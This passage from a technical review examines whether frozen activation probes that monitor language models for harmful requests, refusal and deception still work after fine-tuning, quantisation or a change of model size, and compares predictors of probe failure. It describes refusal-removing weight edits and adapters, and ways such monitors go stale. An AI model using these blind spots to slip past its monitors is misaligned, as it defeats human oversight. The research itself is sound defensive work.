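Scaling matters for angles as well as distances. Like Shire and Kim, Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation on the old model. Without this step, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out.

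### Truthfulness and refusal after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, and their results make direction similarity look more informative. They fitted a truthfulness direction to simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. The directions before and after post-training had high cosine similarity, and probes transferred successfully between the models. Across six sets of statements, the base model's probe scored from 2.3 percentage points lower to 4.7 points higher in accuracy on the chat models than a probe fitted to the chat model itself.

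The refusal direction, fitted to harmful and harmless instructions, had a very low cosine similarity between the base and post-trained Llama models. Du and colleagues tested it by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or removing it while the model runs. Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. This shows that the base model's direction no longer controls refusal, but a frozen probe could still detect harmful requests if they still score differently from harmless ones.

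Tsatsos tested such a probe on the same base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and it worked slightly better after the update. The safety direction had rotated by 24°, a cosine of about 0.91. The two studies got very different similarities from the same pair of models, even though both measured directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the low refusal cosine. Du and colleagues used 128 prompts per group, and if Llama separates them about as well as Varshney's small Qwen model did, noise alone would lower the cosine only to about 0.9. Their extraction method is a more likely cause. They used a chat template for each model and chose each model's most effective token position, which was fourth from last in the base model and last in the chat model. Tsatsos used the same raw text for both models and averaged over the last eight tokens. A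 developer who wants to compare directions should at least keep the prompts, format, token positions and scaling the same.

### What similarity can still do

Similarity is useful for finding large changes. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that, on at least two of the tasks, CKA between a model before and after fine-tuning fell as more of the weights were trainable. So a CKA well below that of earlier, successful updates is a sensible reason to run a labelled retest, although the cause may be something the probe doesn't use. A checkpoint with a high CKA should still be retested.

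A comparison that keeps the original coordinates can support a more reassuring conclusion, but only when almost nothing has changed. In the nearly unchanged reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos set aside, the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. In the distilled models, the average cosine between a prompt's old and new activations was between 0.79 and 0.96, and the probes kept most of their ranking ability. Cosines in that range are weak evidence for either a working probe or a failing one.

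Similarity may also help a developer choose which probe to try first. Suppose a company has validated separate probes for the supervised, preference-trained and final versions of a model, and a customer sends a fine-tune without saying which version it came from. The company could compare the fine-tune with all three and start with the probe for the closest one. It would only need to rank the candidates, which is similar to the layer-matching task on which CKA first did well. Comparing activations in their original coordinates should work better than CKA here, because a frozen probe depends on those coordinates. The closest checkpoint's threshold could still be wrong, as it was for the two Llama models with a CKA of 0.993, so the company would need to retest the chosen probe on the fine-tune.

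### Comparing the probe's own scores

A more specific check would compare the frozen probe's scores on the same prompts before and after the update. Varshney recommends a regression of this kind, which fits the line

new score = α + β × old score + error

The correlation between old and new scores can't reveal a uniform shift, because it stays at 1 if every score moves by the same amount. In the regression, a shift changes α and a uniform stretch changes β. Varshney wants to distinguish a shift from a weakened signal because resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large artificial shift but at most 37% of the accuracy lost to weakening.

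The scatter around this line might flag a stale probe, but the argument for that here is untested. In the earlier example, harmless scores average 0, harmful scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For this example, the table gives the correlation between old and new scores, first on harmless prompts alone and then on a set that is half harmful.

| Update | Correlation, harmless only | Correlation, half harmful | AUROC after |
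|---|---|---|---|
| Shift or uniform stretch | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Half the signal lost | 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Same separation, unrelated variation within each group | 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The rotation is the encouraging case because the estimated-rate check would pass it, but the correlation on the same harmless prompts falls to 0.50. Computing the correlation would take almost no extra work, since a developer who estimates the false-positive rate already has both lists of scores.

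The check does less well in the last two rows. If the only change is that harmful prompts move closer to harmless ones, the correlation on harmless prompts stays at 1 and the check misses the failure. The correlation falls only to 0.94 on the mixed set, and it would hardly fall on ordinary traffic with few harmful prompts. In the final row, the new model separates the groups just as well but orders the prompts within each group differently. The mixed-set correlation is 0.69, slightly lower than for the rotated probe, even though the ranking of harmful above harmless prompts is no worse.

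A low correlation could therefore be a reason to retest the probe, but a high one would not justify skipping the retest. To set a cut-off, a researcher would need fine-tunes on which some probes went stale and others did not, such as those in Duan's benchmark.

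## Do weight distance and the kind of training predict failure?

The kind of training helps predict which probes will fail, but there is little evidence that weight distance does. A developer can check both without running any prompts through the new checkpoint. But both are limited because a probe depends on one direction in the activations, and neither the size of a weight change nor the training method shows what happened to that direction.

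### Measuring the change in the weights

Let W₀ be a weight matrix in the old checkpoint and W₁ the same matrix in the new one. The fine-tuning difference is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. Dividing its norm (the root of its summed squared entries) by the norm of the old matrix gives the relative Frobenius distance:

δ = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F

For example, if W₀ has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), its norm is 5. If fine-tuning changes the 3 to 3.3 and the 4 to 4.4, ΔW has a norm of 0.5 and δ is 0.1. A per-layer distance uses only one layer's matrices, while a whole-model distance sums the squared entries across all layers before taking the square roots. For a LoRA update, ΔW is the correction BA, so a developer can calculate its size from the adapter alone.

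Weight distance is undefined between models of different sizes, because matrices of different shapes can't be subtracted. It can be computed for two independently trained networks of the same shape, but the result means little. For example, a network might have two hidden neurons with incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 5 and 2. Every output stays the same, yet the relative distance between the two versions is 0.82. With ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged.

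Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so each neuron normally keeps its place and the difference between the old and new weights is meaningful. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) study methods that predict a model's attributes from its weights, which work among models fine-tuned from the same original. They improved on these methods by using each model's displacement from a shared reference instead of its raw weights. Their method uses the pattern of the displacement, which a single distance doesn't capture.

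### Equal distances can have very different effects

A matrix that writes to the residual stream adds Wz to the activations, where z is the matrix's input. An update to that matrix therefore changes the probe's score directly by

w · (ΔW z)

The norm of ΔW only loosely constrains how far the probe's score moves. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes randomly in every entry, the score typically moves by about ‖ΔW‖_F × ‖w‖ × ‖z‖ / 4,096. A change of the same norm aimed entirely at moving z along w moves the score 4,096 times as far. Real fine-tunes fall between these extremes, but a small, well-aimed change can move the score more than a large, scattered one.

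Whether a probe fails also depends on which layers the training changed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined 20 public fine-tunes, including a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a LoRA adapter designed to stop it from refusing. The adapter changed only layers 48 to 63, so the refusal direction at layer 28 had a cosine of 1.00 with the original. A frozen probe that reads the prompt at layer 28 would give the same scores as before, even though the whole-model weight distance is above zero. If the probe reads the response instead, its scores could still change because the new model may write different text.

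A developer should therefore count only weight changes up to the probe's layer. If those weights and the input format are unchanged, a prompt probe's scores cannot change except through rounding. Weight distance can justify skipping a retest only in this case.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

No published study appears to have tested weight distance against a frozen probe's performance.

Han and Takahashi come closest to answering this question. They measured δ for one matrix in a middle layer of each fine-tune and scored the models on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. They also built a small weight edit that strengthens refusal and measured how much it improved each model. Across the 12 smallest fine-tunes, δ and the improvement were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.05).

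The refusal direction was not a much better predictor. Its cosine with the original model's direction had a rank correlation of only −0.23 with the overall loss in benchmark scores. One coding model kept a cosine near 1 but lost almost 14 points. Han and Takahashi conclude that these correlations "do not support a deployment gate". Their results concern behaviour rather than probes, and measuring a single matrix can miss changes elsewhere. They also found that the weight changes aligned with the refusal direction about as little as with a random direction, which may partly explain why the size of the changes was a poor predictor.

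*RL's Razor* (2025) compared possible predictors of how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. Three measures of weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, and two measures of activation change scored 0.52 and 0.55. Forward KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed on the new task, was the best predictor, with a score of 0.96. Some models forgot a lot after small weight changes, and others had large weight changes without forgetting.

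The KL result has not held up consistently in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) points out that it came from a simple network on a task resembling handwritten-digit recognition. When the researchers tested it on two language models, KL rose with forgetting on one dataset but often fell as forgetting increased on the other. Each combination of model and task had only six data points. A model can also forget a skill without damaging a probe, or the reverse.

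Measures that include direction look more promising. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), models that became less safe during harmless fine-tuning had drifted steadily towards particular "danger directions" in their weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) splits ΔW into its principal directions and checks whether new activations line up with them. A similar measure for a probe would be

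δ_w = ‖wᵀΔW‖ / ‖wᵀW₀‖

which compares the change along the probe's direction with what the old matrix already wrote there. Nobody seems to have tested it on frozen probes, but one study of model steering measured the same quantity for a different kind of direction.

### An edit that survived while its effect faded

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them. An earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop. One edit weakened refusal by removing some or all of what each matrix writes along the refusal direction d. In the full version, the new matrix is

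W′ = W − d dᵀW

The other edit strengthened a direction associated with short answers. The researchers then trained each edited model in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning on general question-and-answer data and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using a separate model to score responses.

The refusal edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 61% but reversed almost none of the edit. The table gives averages over the five models.

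| Edit | Further training | Overall weight change | Change along d | Edit undone | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | Supervised | about 0.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 69% |
| Less refusal | RLHF | about 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Shorter answers | Supervised | about 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% | 27% |
| Shorter answers | RLHF | about 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.01% | −3% |

"Edit undone" is the share of the original strength along d that training restored. The overall change is an estimate from the paper's figures for random directions, which should be close to δ.

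Across all 20 runs, the correlation between the amount of the edit that training reversed and the amount of its effect that disappeared was 0.23, which is not statistically significant. A developer who checked that the edit was still in the weights would have wrongly concluded that the model still complied with harmful requests. Glass and colleagues think the models learned other ways to refuse, but did not identify any. They measured only direct reversal of the edit, and only in the two types of matrix that held it.

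The change along d looks slightly more promising as a predictor. It was larger for refusal than for short answers under supervised fine-tuning, and so was the loss of effect, while the overall weight change was about the same. This gives some support to a measure like δ_w, but the evidence is only a handful of averages. The two kinds of training also used different data and learning rates, and Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them.

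The evidence is indirect because no one ran a frozen probe on these models. A probe might still have worked on a model whose refusals had returned, or failed on one whose behaviour looked unchanged.

The estimates also suggest that a simple cut-off on δ would flag the wrong updates. If weights are normally distributed, rounding them to the best 16 fixed values leaves a typical error of about 10% of their standard deviation, so storing weights in 4 bits should give a δ near 0.1. That is more than ten times the estimated change from supervised fine-tuning. Yet Duan found that quantisation rarely made probes stale, while fine-tuning often did. Duan did not report weight distances, so this comparison has not been checked on the same checkpoints.

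### What the name of a training method leaves out

Two fine-tuning runs with the same label can use very different data. Glass and colleagues estimate that refusals made up only about 0.1% of their supervised data, or some 260 of 262,144 examples. They think these examples helped restore refusal, although they did not test this by varying the number. A label such as "general instruction data" would not have shown that the data included refusals.

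The stated purpose of a public fine-tune can also be a poor guide to how training changes its safety. Han and Takahashi found that a Qwen model trained on harmful examples lost 2.7 points on their safety benchmarks, while one trained for competitive programming lost 13.5. Another, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 points on safety but refused far more harmless requests. These are behavioural results from one model family.

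Many descriptions are also incomplete. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small models and kept the 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned relevant training or safety terms. A language model classified 1,060 of those descriptions as stating the training method and only 362 as identifying the dataset. A company that fine-tunes its own models can keep better records, but one that downloads them may not know enough about their training to apply a rule based on it.

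Finer distinctions between kinds of training do not always replicate across studies. QLoRA did the most damage in Duan's benchmark, but in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* it did less damage than LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B. In that study, a LoRA update with 256 examples lowered standard probes' AUROC by 8.1 points, while QLoRA reached the staleness limit at 512 examples.

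Reinforcement learning may be an exception, where a small weight change does accompany a working probe. Tsatsos found that frozen probes still worked on reinforcement-learning checkpoints with nearly unchanged activations, and cites Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that such training changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

### Duan's failure predictor

Duan tested whether information available before evaluating an update can predict how much AUROC a frozen probe will lose. The predictor uses the type of update, the language model, the probe's target and the layer. It also uses the probe's quality on the old model, including its AUROC and its true-positive rates at fixed false-positive rates. The remaining inputs describe the geometry of the old activations, such as the distance between the positive and negative examples' averages and how much each group varies.

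Duan compared several standard machine-learning methods with eight lookup tables. The simplest table always predicts the average loss in the training data. The most detailed one predicts the average for the same update, layer, target and model. If the training data has no exact match, it uses whichever of those details do appear there.

In each test, the predictor was trained on all but one group of cases, then ranked the cases in that group by predicted loss. The scores below are average rank correlations between predicted and actual change, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Duan decided in advance to count the predictor as successful if it beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two of the four tests.

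| Left out of training | Number of groups | Best table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 12 | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One probe target | 4 | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One language model | 2 | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One update family | 6 | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

The predictor passed three tests but missed the margin for a new language model. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other, and this result is weak evidence of how it would do with more. It is still the most relevant test for a developer whose model is neither Gemma-2-2B nor Qwen2.5-7B. The gain for a new probe target may also be partly luck, because Duan compares the best of 16 combinations of method and inputs with the best of only eight tables.

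Most of the predictive power comes from basic facts about the update and the probe. Those facts alone gave a rank correlation of 0.669, and adding probe quality and geometry raised it to 0.703. Even with every input, the predictions were off by an average of 0.024 AUROC, about half the drop that makes a probe stale. So the predictor is more useful for deciding which probes to retest first than for clearing any of them. Duan reports that after retesting 30% of the cases, a team using the predictor could find up to 38 percentage points more of the stale probes than with a simpler ordering.

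The predictor can rank the probes on a new checkpoint by risk, but none of its inputs measures the checkpoint itself. It would therefore make the same prediction for a given probe on two LoRA safety fine-tunes of the same model, even if one had ruined the probe and the other had left it intact. Its inputs also omit the amount of training, though adding it might not help much, since damage did not grow with training steps in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs.

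It also predicts only changes in AUROC, so it would miss the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found.

### Do the tests use genuinely new updates?

The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning inflates some of these scores. When Duan leaves out one probe target, the held-out cases still include both kinds of update. A predictor given only the kind of update could reach a rank correlation of 0.82 on those cases if every fine-tune did more damage than every quantised version. Leaving out one update avoids this because all the held-out cases then come from the same update. However, five of those 12 tests cover quantised models, where most of the changes being ranked are too small to matter.

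The largest gain, for a new update family, has a more serious weakness. Duan counts LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, although they make almost exactly the same probes stale. When Duan leaves out either one, the same adapters remain in the training data in the other form, so two of the six tests do not involve an unfamiliar update.

The test that leaves out one update has the same problem in six of its 12 groups. The duplicates probably help the predictor more than they help the tables, because its inputs also include whether a fine-tune's purpose matches what the probe detects. The predictor can use this to connect a privacy adapter with its merged copy, while a table with no data on the update falls back on a broader average.

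This criticism is inferred from the benchmark's design, and the reported averages don't show how large the effect is. If the predictor had ranked the two LoRA families perfectly, its average over the other four would be 0.58, compared with the reported 0.717 over all six. Its actual average over those four is probably higher than 0.58, since a perfect ranking is unlikely.

A fairer test would leave out both forms of each adapter together. Leaving out all the fine-tunes at once would be stricter, but only 16 stale probes would remain to learn from. Testing a flag for whole checkpoints would also require several separately trained fine-tunes of each kind, to show whether measuring the new weights or activations helps predict failure beyond what the label already does.

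## Does validation on one model size carry to another?

A probe's error rates on one model size poorly predict its error rates on another. Researchers can convert a probe to read a model of a different size, and converted probes often rank examples well. But some do no better than chance, and no measurement made without labeled data has reliably predicted which ones will fail. The method for building a probe carries over better than the probe itself, as long as the original tests were varied enough to expose the method's weaknesses.

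### Why the old weights do not fit

The smallest Gemma 3 model that Kumar tested has 1 billion parameters, 26 layers and activation vectors of 1,152 numbers. The largest has 27 billion parameters, 62 layers and activation vectors of 5,376 numbers. A linear probe fitted to the smallest model cannot run on the largest because their activation vectors differ in length.

Layer numbers don't correspond across model sizes either. Kumar's probe worked best at layer 27 of the largest model, and the smallest has no layer 27. Relative depth is only a rough substitute for layer number, because the best layers were 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% of the way through the four models. These differences may not matter much, since every layer beyond the first 30% of each model had an AUROC above 0.996 on the basic test.

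Even two models of the same shape can use different coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one runs on the other without an error message. But when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between them, the average AUROC was about chance, at 0.48 on trivia questions and 0.50 on unsafe responses. Each model develops its own coordinates during training, so the 17th number in a Llama vector need not mean the same thing as the 17th in a Mistral vector.

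### A translated probe or a validated recipe

To translate a probe, the developer keeps its fitted decision rule and converts the new model's activations into a form the rule can use. The developer can instead fit a new probe to the new model by following a recipe, which is the procedure for building a probe: the training examples, how to label them, the type of probe, and which layers and tokens it uses.

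Hollinsworth and colleagues specify layers by relative depth, so the same rule can be applied to a model of any size. Their probes read six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, or roughly layers 8 to 23 in a 26-layer model and 19 to 56 in a 62-layer one. They also checked that the same training settings worked on several models.

Translating a probe to a new model can avoid labelling, but the developer won't know its error rates on that model until someone tests it with labelled data. Training a new probe with the same recipe requires labels from the start, which for deception may mean making new ones, but the developer can set some aside to measure the new probe's error rates.

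In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers moved probes between two very small Pythia models, from one with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The translated probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those about code and language. Refitting the probes on the same features restored their performance, so the recipe for training probes worked where the translated probes had failed.

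One way to translate a probe is to fit an affine map between the two models' activations, as Dingeto did between checkpoints of one model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses such maps to transfer steering directions from a smaller model to Gemma 2 9B. The method in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also learns which layers correspond, and it beat the alternatives at applying one model's hallucination probe to another.

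A learned map between models' activations can preserve one direction while losing much of the rest. *VERS* (2026) presents a tool that describes a model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The tool was developed on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and applied to larger models through fitted maps. A direction that shortened the models' reasoning worked at every size up to 235 billion parameters, after its strength was tuned for each model. But the rebuilt activations captured only 33% to 39% of the variation in the larger models, compared with 63% in the original. A probe that depends on the missing detail would fail after such a mapping.

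### Describing a prompt by its distance from anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map for each pair of models. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe any new activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

where a₁ to a_k are the anchors and the angle between two vectors u and v is arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)). The description has k numbers, however long the activation vectors are.

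For example, suppose a model with two-dimensional activations represents a prompt as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the prompt and the anchors are 45° and 90°. A model with three-dimensional activations might represent the same prompt as (0, 0, 2) and the same anchors as (0, 3, 3) and (5, 0, 0). The angles are again 45° and 90°, so a probe trained on these angles would give the prompt the same score in both models.

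Rotating all the activations or scaling them equally leaves the angles between them unchanged, but adding the same vector to every activation can change those angles. Anchors therefore may not protect a probe against such a shift.

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to choose matching layers. They call this the global version; the local version uses a single layer. They used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. Moving a probe to a new model requires one pass over the anchors, with no labels or retraining.

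The method depends on different models arranging the anchors in similar ways. Bakker and Louizos tested this by hiding which anchor was which and matching the anchors between two models by their distances alone. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. On one dataset, the rate ranged from 46.8% for models of the same family to 5.3% for models of different families.

### How well the transferred probes worked

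The main tests used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the trivia test, the probe predicted which answer to a multiple-choice question was correct, just before the model answered. In the safety test, it predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label the model's response unsafe. In a third test, on four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a probe predicted after 128 tokens whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct.

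For each new model, Bakker and Louizos tested the source probe that had worked best on the other source models, using the new model's labels only to score the result. The table gives AUROC, with the trivia row averaged over six versions of three question sets.

| Task | Standard probe trained on the new model | Anchored probe trained on the new model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
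| Trivia: correct answer | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 |
| BeaverTails: unsafe response | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat: unsafe response | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500: correct solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Using anchors reduces a probe's performance only slightly when the model stays the same. Probes transferred to a new model kept most of their ranking ability, and on mathematics they did as well as standard probes trained on that model.

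The losses are larger at a fixed false-positive rate. With 10% false positives, anchored probes trained on the new model caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails responses, while transferred ones caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 53%. These comparisons also set the threshold on the new model's own responses, so they don't show what would happen if a developer kept the old threshold.

The scale of the anchor descriptions differs between models, which could make an old threshold unreliable. When Bakker and Louizos transferred a small neural network instead of a linear probe, its AUROC on BeaverTails was only 0.577. Rescaling the descriptions with the new model's own anchor averages and standard deviations raised it to 0.765. Rescaling barely changed the AUROC of linear probes, but a uniform shift in their scores would not affect AUROC.

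Changing the data as well as the model lowered performance further. A probe trained on BeaverTails, then transferred to another model and tested on Toxic-chat, had an AUROC of 0.651. In the other direction, from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, the AUROC was 0.796.

### Moving up in size and moving down

Bakker and Louizos tested size more directly with three Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The table's rows show which model they trained the anchored probe on, and its columns show which model they used it on.

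| Trained on | Used on 1B | Used on 8B | Used on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe's performance on one model size did not reliably predict its performance on another. The probe from the 1B model worked far better on the 70B model than on its own, so validating it on the 1B model would have greatly underestimated its performance on the larger one. The probe from the 70B model had an AUROC of 0.960 on that model but was no better than guessing on the 1B model.

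Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger models still contain the features that the 1B probe uses, but a probe trained on a larger model may rely on distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. The 1B model has also learned fewer of the answers, so there is less for any probe to detect.

Otherwise, the difference in size between two models did not predict how well a probe transferred. In the six-model safety test, the average AUROC was 0.814 whether or not both models were in the same size group (3–4B or 7–8B). It was slightly higher for models in the same family (0.849) than for models in different families (0.808). The size groups cover a narrow range, but the results don't support treating a larger change in parameter count as a larger risk.

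### Failures that nobody could predict without labels

Several transferred probes failed even though a probe trained on the new model could still detect the property. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Probes from other models predicted its success at mathematics with an AUROC of only 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787. Bakker and Louizos mention a possible cause, which is that GPT-OSS routes each token through only some of its parts. But transferred trivia probes reached 0.944 on the same model, so the failure was specific to the task.

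On the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. Some BeaverTails probes also transferred badly to newer models, though those results are uncertain. Only 1.5% of GPT-OSS's responses were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200.

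The new model's accuracy on the questions was the best predictor of transferred AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset. Part of this correlation must come from the datasets, because the models were much more accurate on SciQ than on TruthfulQA. The larger problem is that measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, and a developer who has those can test the probe directly.

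The label-free measures did much worse. Bakker and Louizos tested whether safety probes transferred better between models that arranged the anchors similarly. The rank correlation between this similarity and AUROC was 0.146 over 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, and its 95% interval included zero. CKA between the models did not reliably predict transfer either. New examples were farther from the nearest anchor in the harder of the two dataset changes, but Bakker and Louizos found only a moderate association overall and do not present this distance as a general predictor.

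Transfer can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.829, while one moved the other way had 0.429. CKA could not have flagged only the second, and neither could any other symmetric measure, because they give the same value whichever model comes first. Bakker and Louizos averaged the two directions before testing anchor agreement, which removes this problem, but the correlation was still weak.

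For deception, the evidence on anchors comes from a limited study of even smaller models. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained anchored probes on instructed lies about 24 facts and transferred them between three model families of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.933, or 0.821 when the instructions for eliciting lies also changed.

But the lying prompts were longer than the honest ones. After Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to match the lengths, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held at 0.87 to 0.90. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the experiment can't establish whether the original probe had detected length or the filler disrupted it.

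### Anchored probes after a fine-tune

Anchors may also make a probe last longer across updates to a model of the same size. Bakker and Louizos also tried anchored probes on their four refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5, which used LoRA or QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses across the four fine-tunes.

| Model | Standard probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers together |
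|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probe's average AUROC loss was never large enough for it to count as stale. However, the standard probes each read one layer, while the best anchored probe combined six. Among single-layer probes, anchors reduced the AUROC loss on the smaller model and increased it on the larger one. Combining layers, rather than anchors, may therefore explain much of the improvement. A fair test would include a standard probe that reads the same six layers.

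A flag that works for one kind of probe may need a different cut-off for another. The same Qwen2.5-7B fine-tune lowered the standard probe's AUROC by 0.081 and the six-layer anchored probe's by 0.003.

### A size effect that came from narrow data

Kumar tested the same probe-training method at several model sizes, fitting new deception probes to Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters instead of translating an existing probe. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. The probes read the last token of each response.

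He then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a small child or a robot, and scored the responses with the same probes. In a second experiment, on the 4B and 27B models, he added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four.

| Model | Plain responses | Eight styles, first experiment | Four unseen styles, plain training | Four unseen styles, varied training |
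|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | – | – |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | – | – |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The first experiment suggests that deception probes become more fragile in larger models, at least above 4B. Kumar attributes this to the plain training data, which let the probes rely on small differences in wording between honest and false answers. Larger models follow a style instruction more faithfully, so their answers keep fewer of those differences. When trained on varied data, the 27B probe did as well as the 4B one, and Kumar concludes that the training data caused the apparent effect of size.

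The conclusion about size is sound for these two models, but varied training accounts for only a small part of the recovery. At 27B, varied training raised the AUROC on unseen styles from 0.921 to 0.983. The larger rise, from 0.485 to 0.921, came before any change to the training data. Kumar attributes this rise to using layer 34 instead of layer 27 in the second experiment. The 4B probe with plain training also did much better in the second experiment, and Kumar doesn't explain why.

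Narrow data can also explain the bad choice of layer. On plain responses, nearly every layer of the 27B model looked almost perfect, so Kumar could not use the test to tell a robust layer from a fragile one. A developer who validated the recipe only on plain responses would have seen an AUROC of at least 0.998 at all four sizes and missed this weakness.

The range of inputs on which a probe works may also change with model size. A probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.854 on MASK at 4B but only 0.222 at 27B. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer caused such failures and concluded that it did not. That check is hard to rely on because he reports an average AUROC of 0.602 for the original 27B transfers, while the six individual results average 0.418. He also did not test whether varied training would fix these failures.

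It is also uncertain whether any of these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. On the 4B and 27B models, where Kumar scored these examples separately, the probes detected them as well as they detected real falsehoods. The probes may therefore be responding to the instruction, and a recipe validated on such data has been tested only for instructed lying. Four sizes of one model family are also a small sample compared with the UK AI Security Institute's results across 31 models.

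Parameter count is useful for an out-of-range flag only as a yes-or-no check, where any change in the count means the probe needs a labelled test. A cut-off such as "retest deception probes above 12 billion parameters" would have fitted Kumar's first experiment but failed on his second.

### Which measures still work across sizes

Many of the measures used on fine-tunes have no meaning between models of different sizes.

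| Measure | Defined across sizes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Yes | It compares how alike the prompts are within each model |
| Anchor-based similarity | Yes | Every model has one angle per anchor |
| Score distribution of a translated probe | Yes | Every prompt has one score |
| Weight distance | No | The matrices have different shapes |
| Drift of each feature, or of the average activation | No | The coordinates do not correspond |
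| Angle between probe directions | No | The vectors have different lengths |

A developer can compute CKA and anchor agreement, but neither reliably predicted transfer in Bakker and Louizos's safety tests. Score distributions look more promising for checking the threshold. A developer could run stored harmless prompts through both models, score them with the translated probe, and apply Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check. Shire and Kim tested the check only on updates that kept the vector length, so its accuracy across sizes is unknown. The check would not work for a newly fitted probe, because that probe's scores have their own scale and threshold.

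A learned map can convert the larger model's activations to the smaller model's coordinates, which makes the undefined activation measures computable. Any drift measured this way would combine real differences between the models with errors in the map. In *VERS*, the rebuilt activations missed more than 60% of the variation in the larger models, so much of the measured drift could come from the map.

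## Do the flags work for probes of deception and hidden goals?

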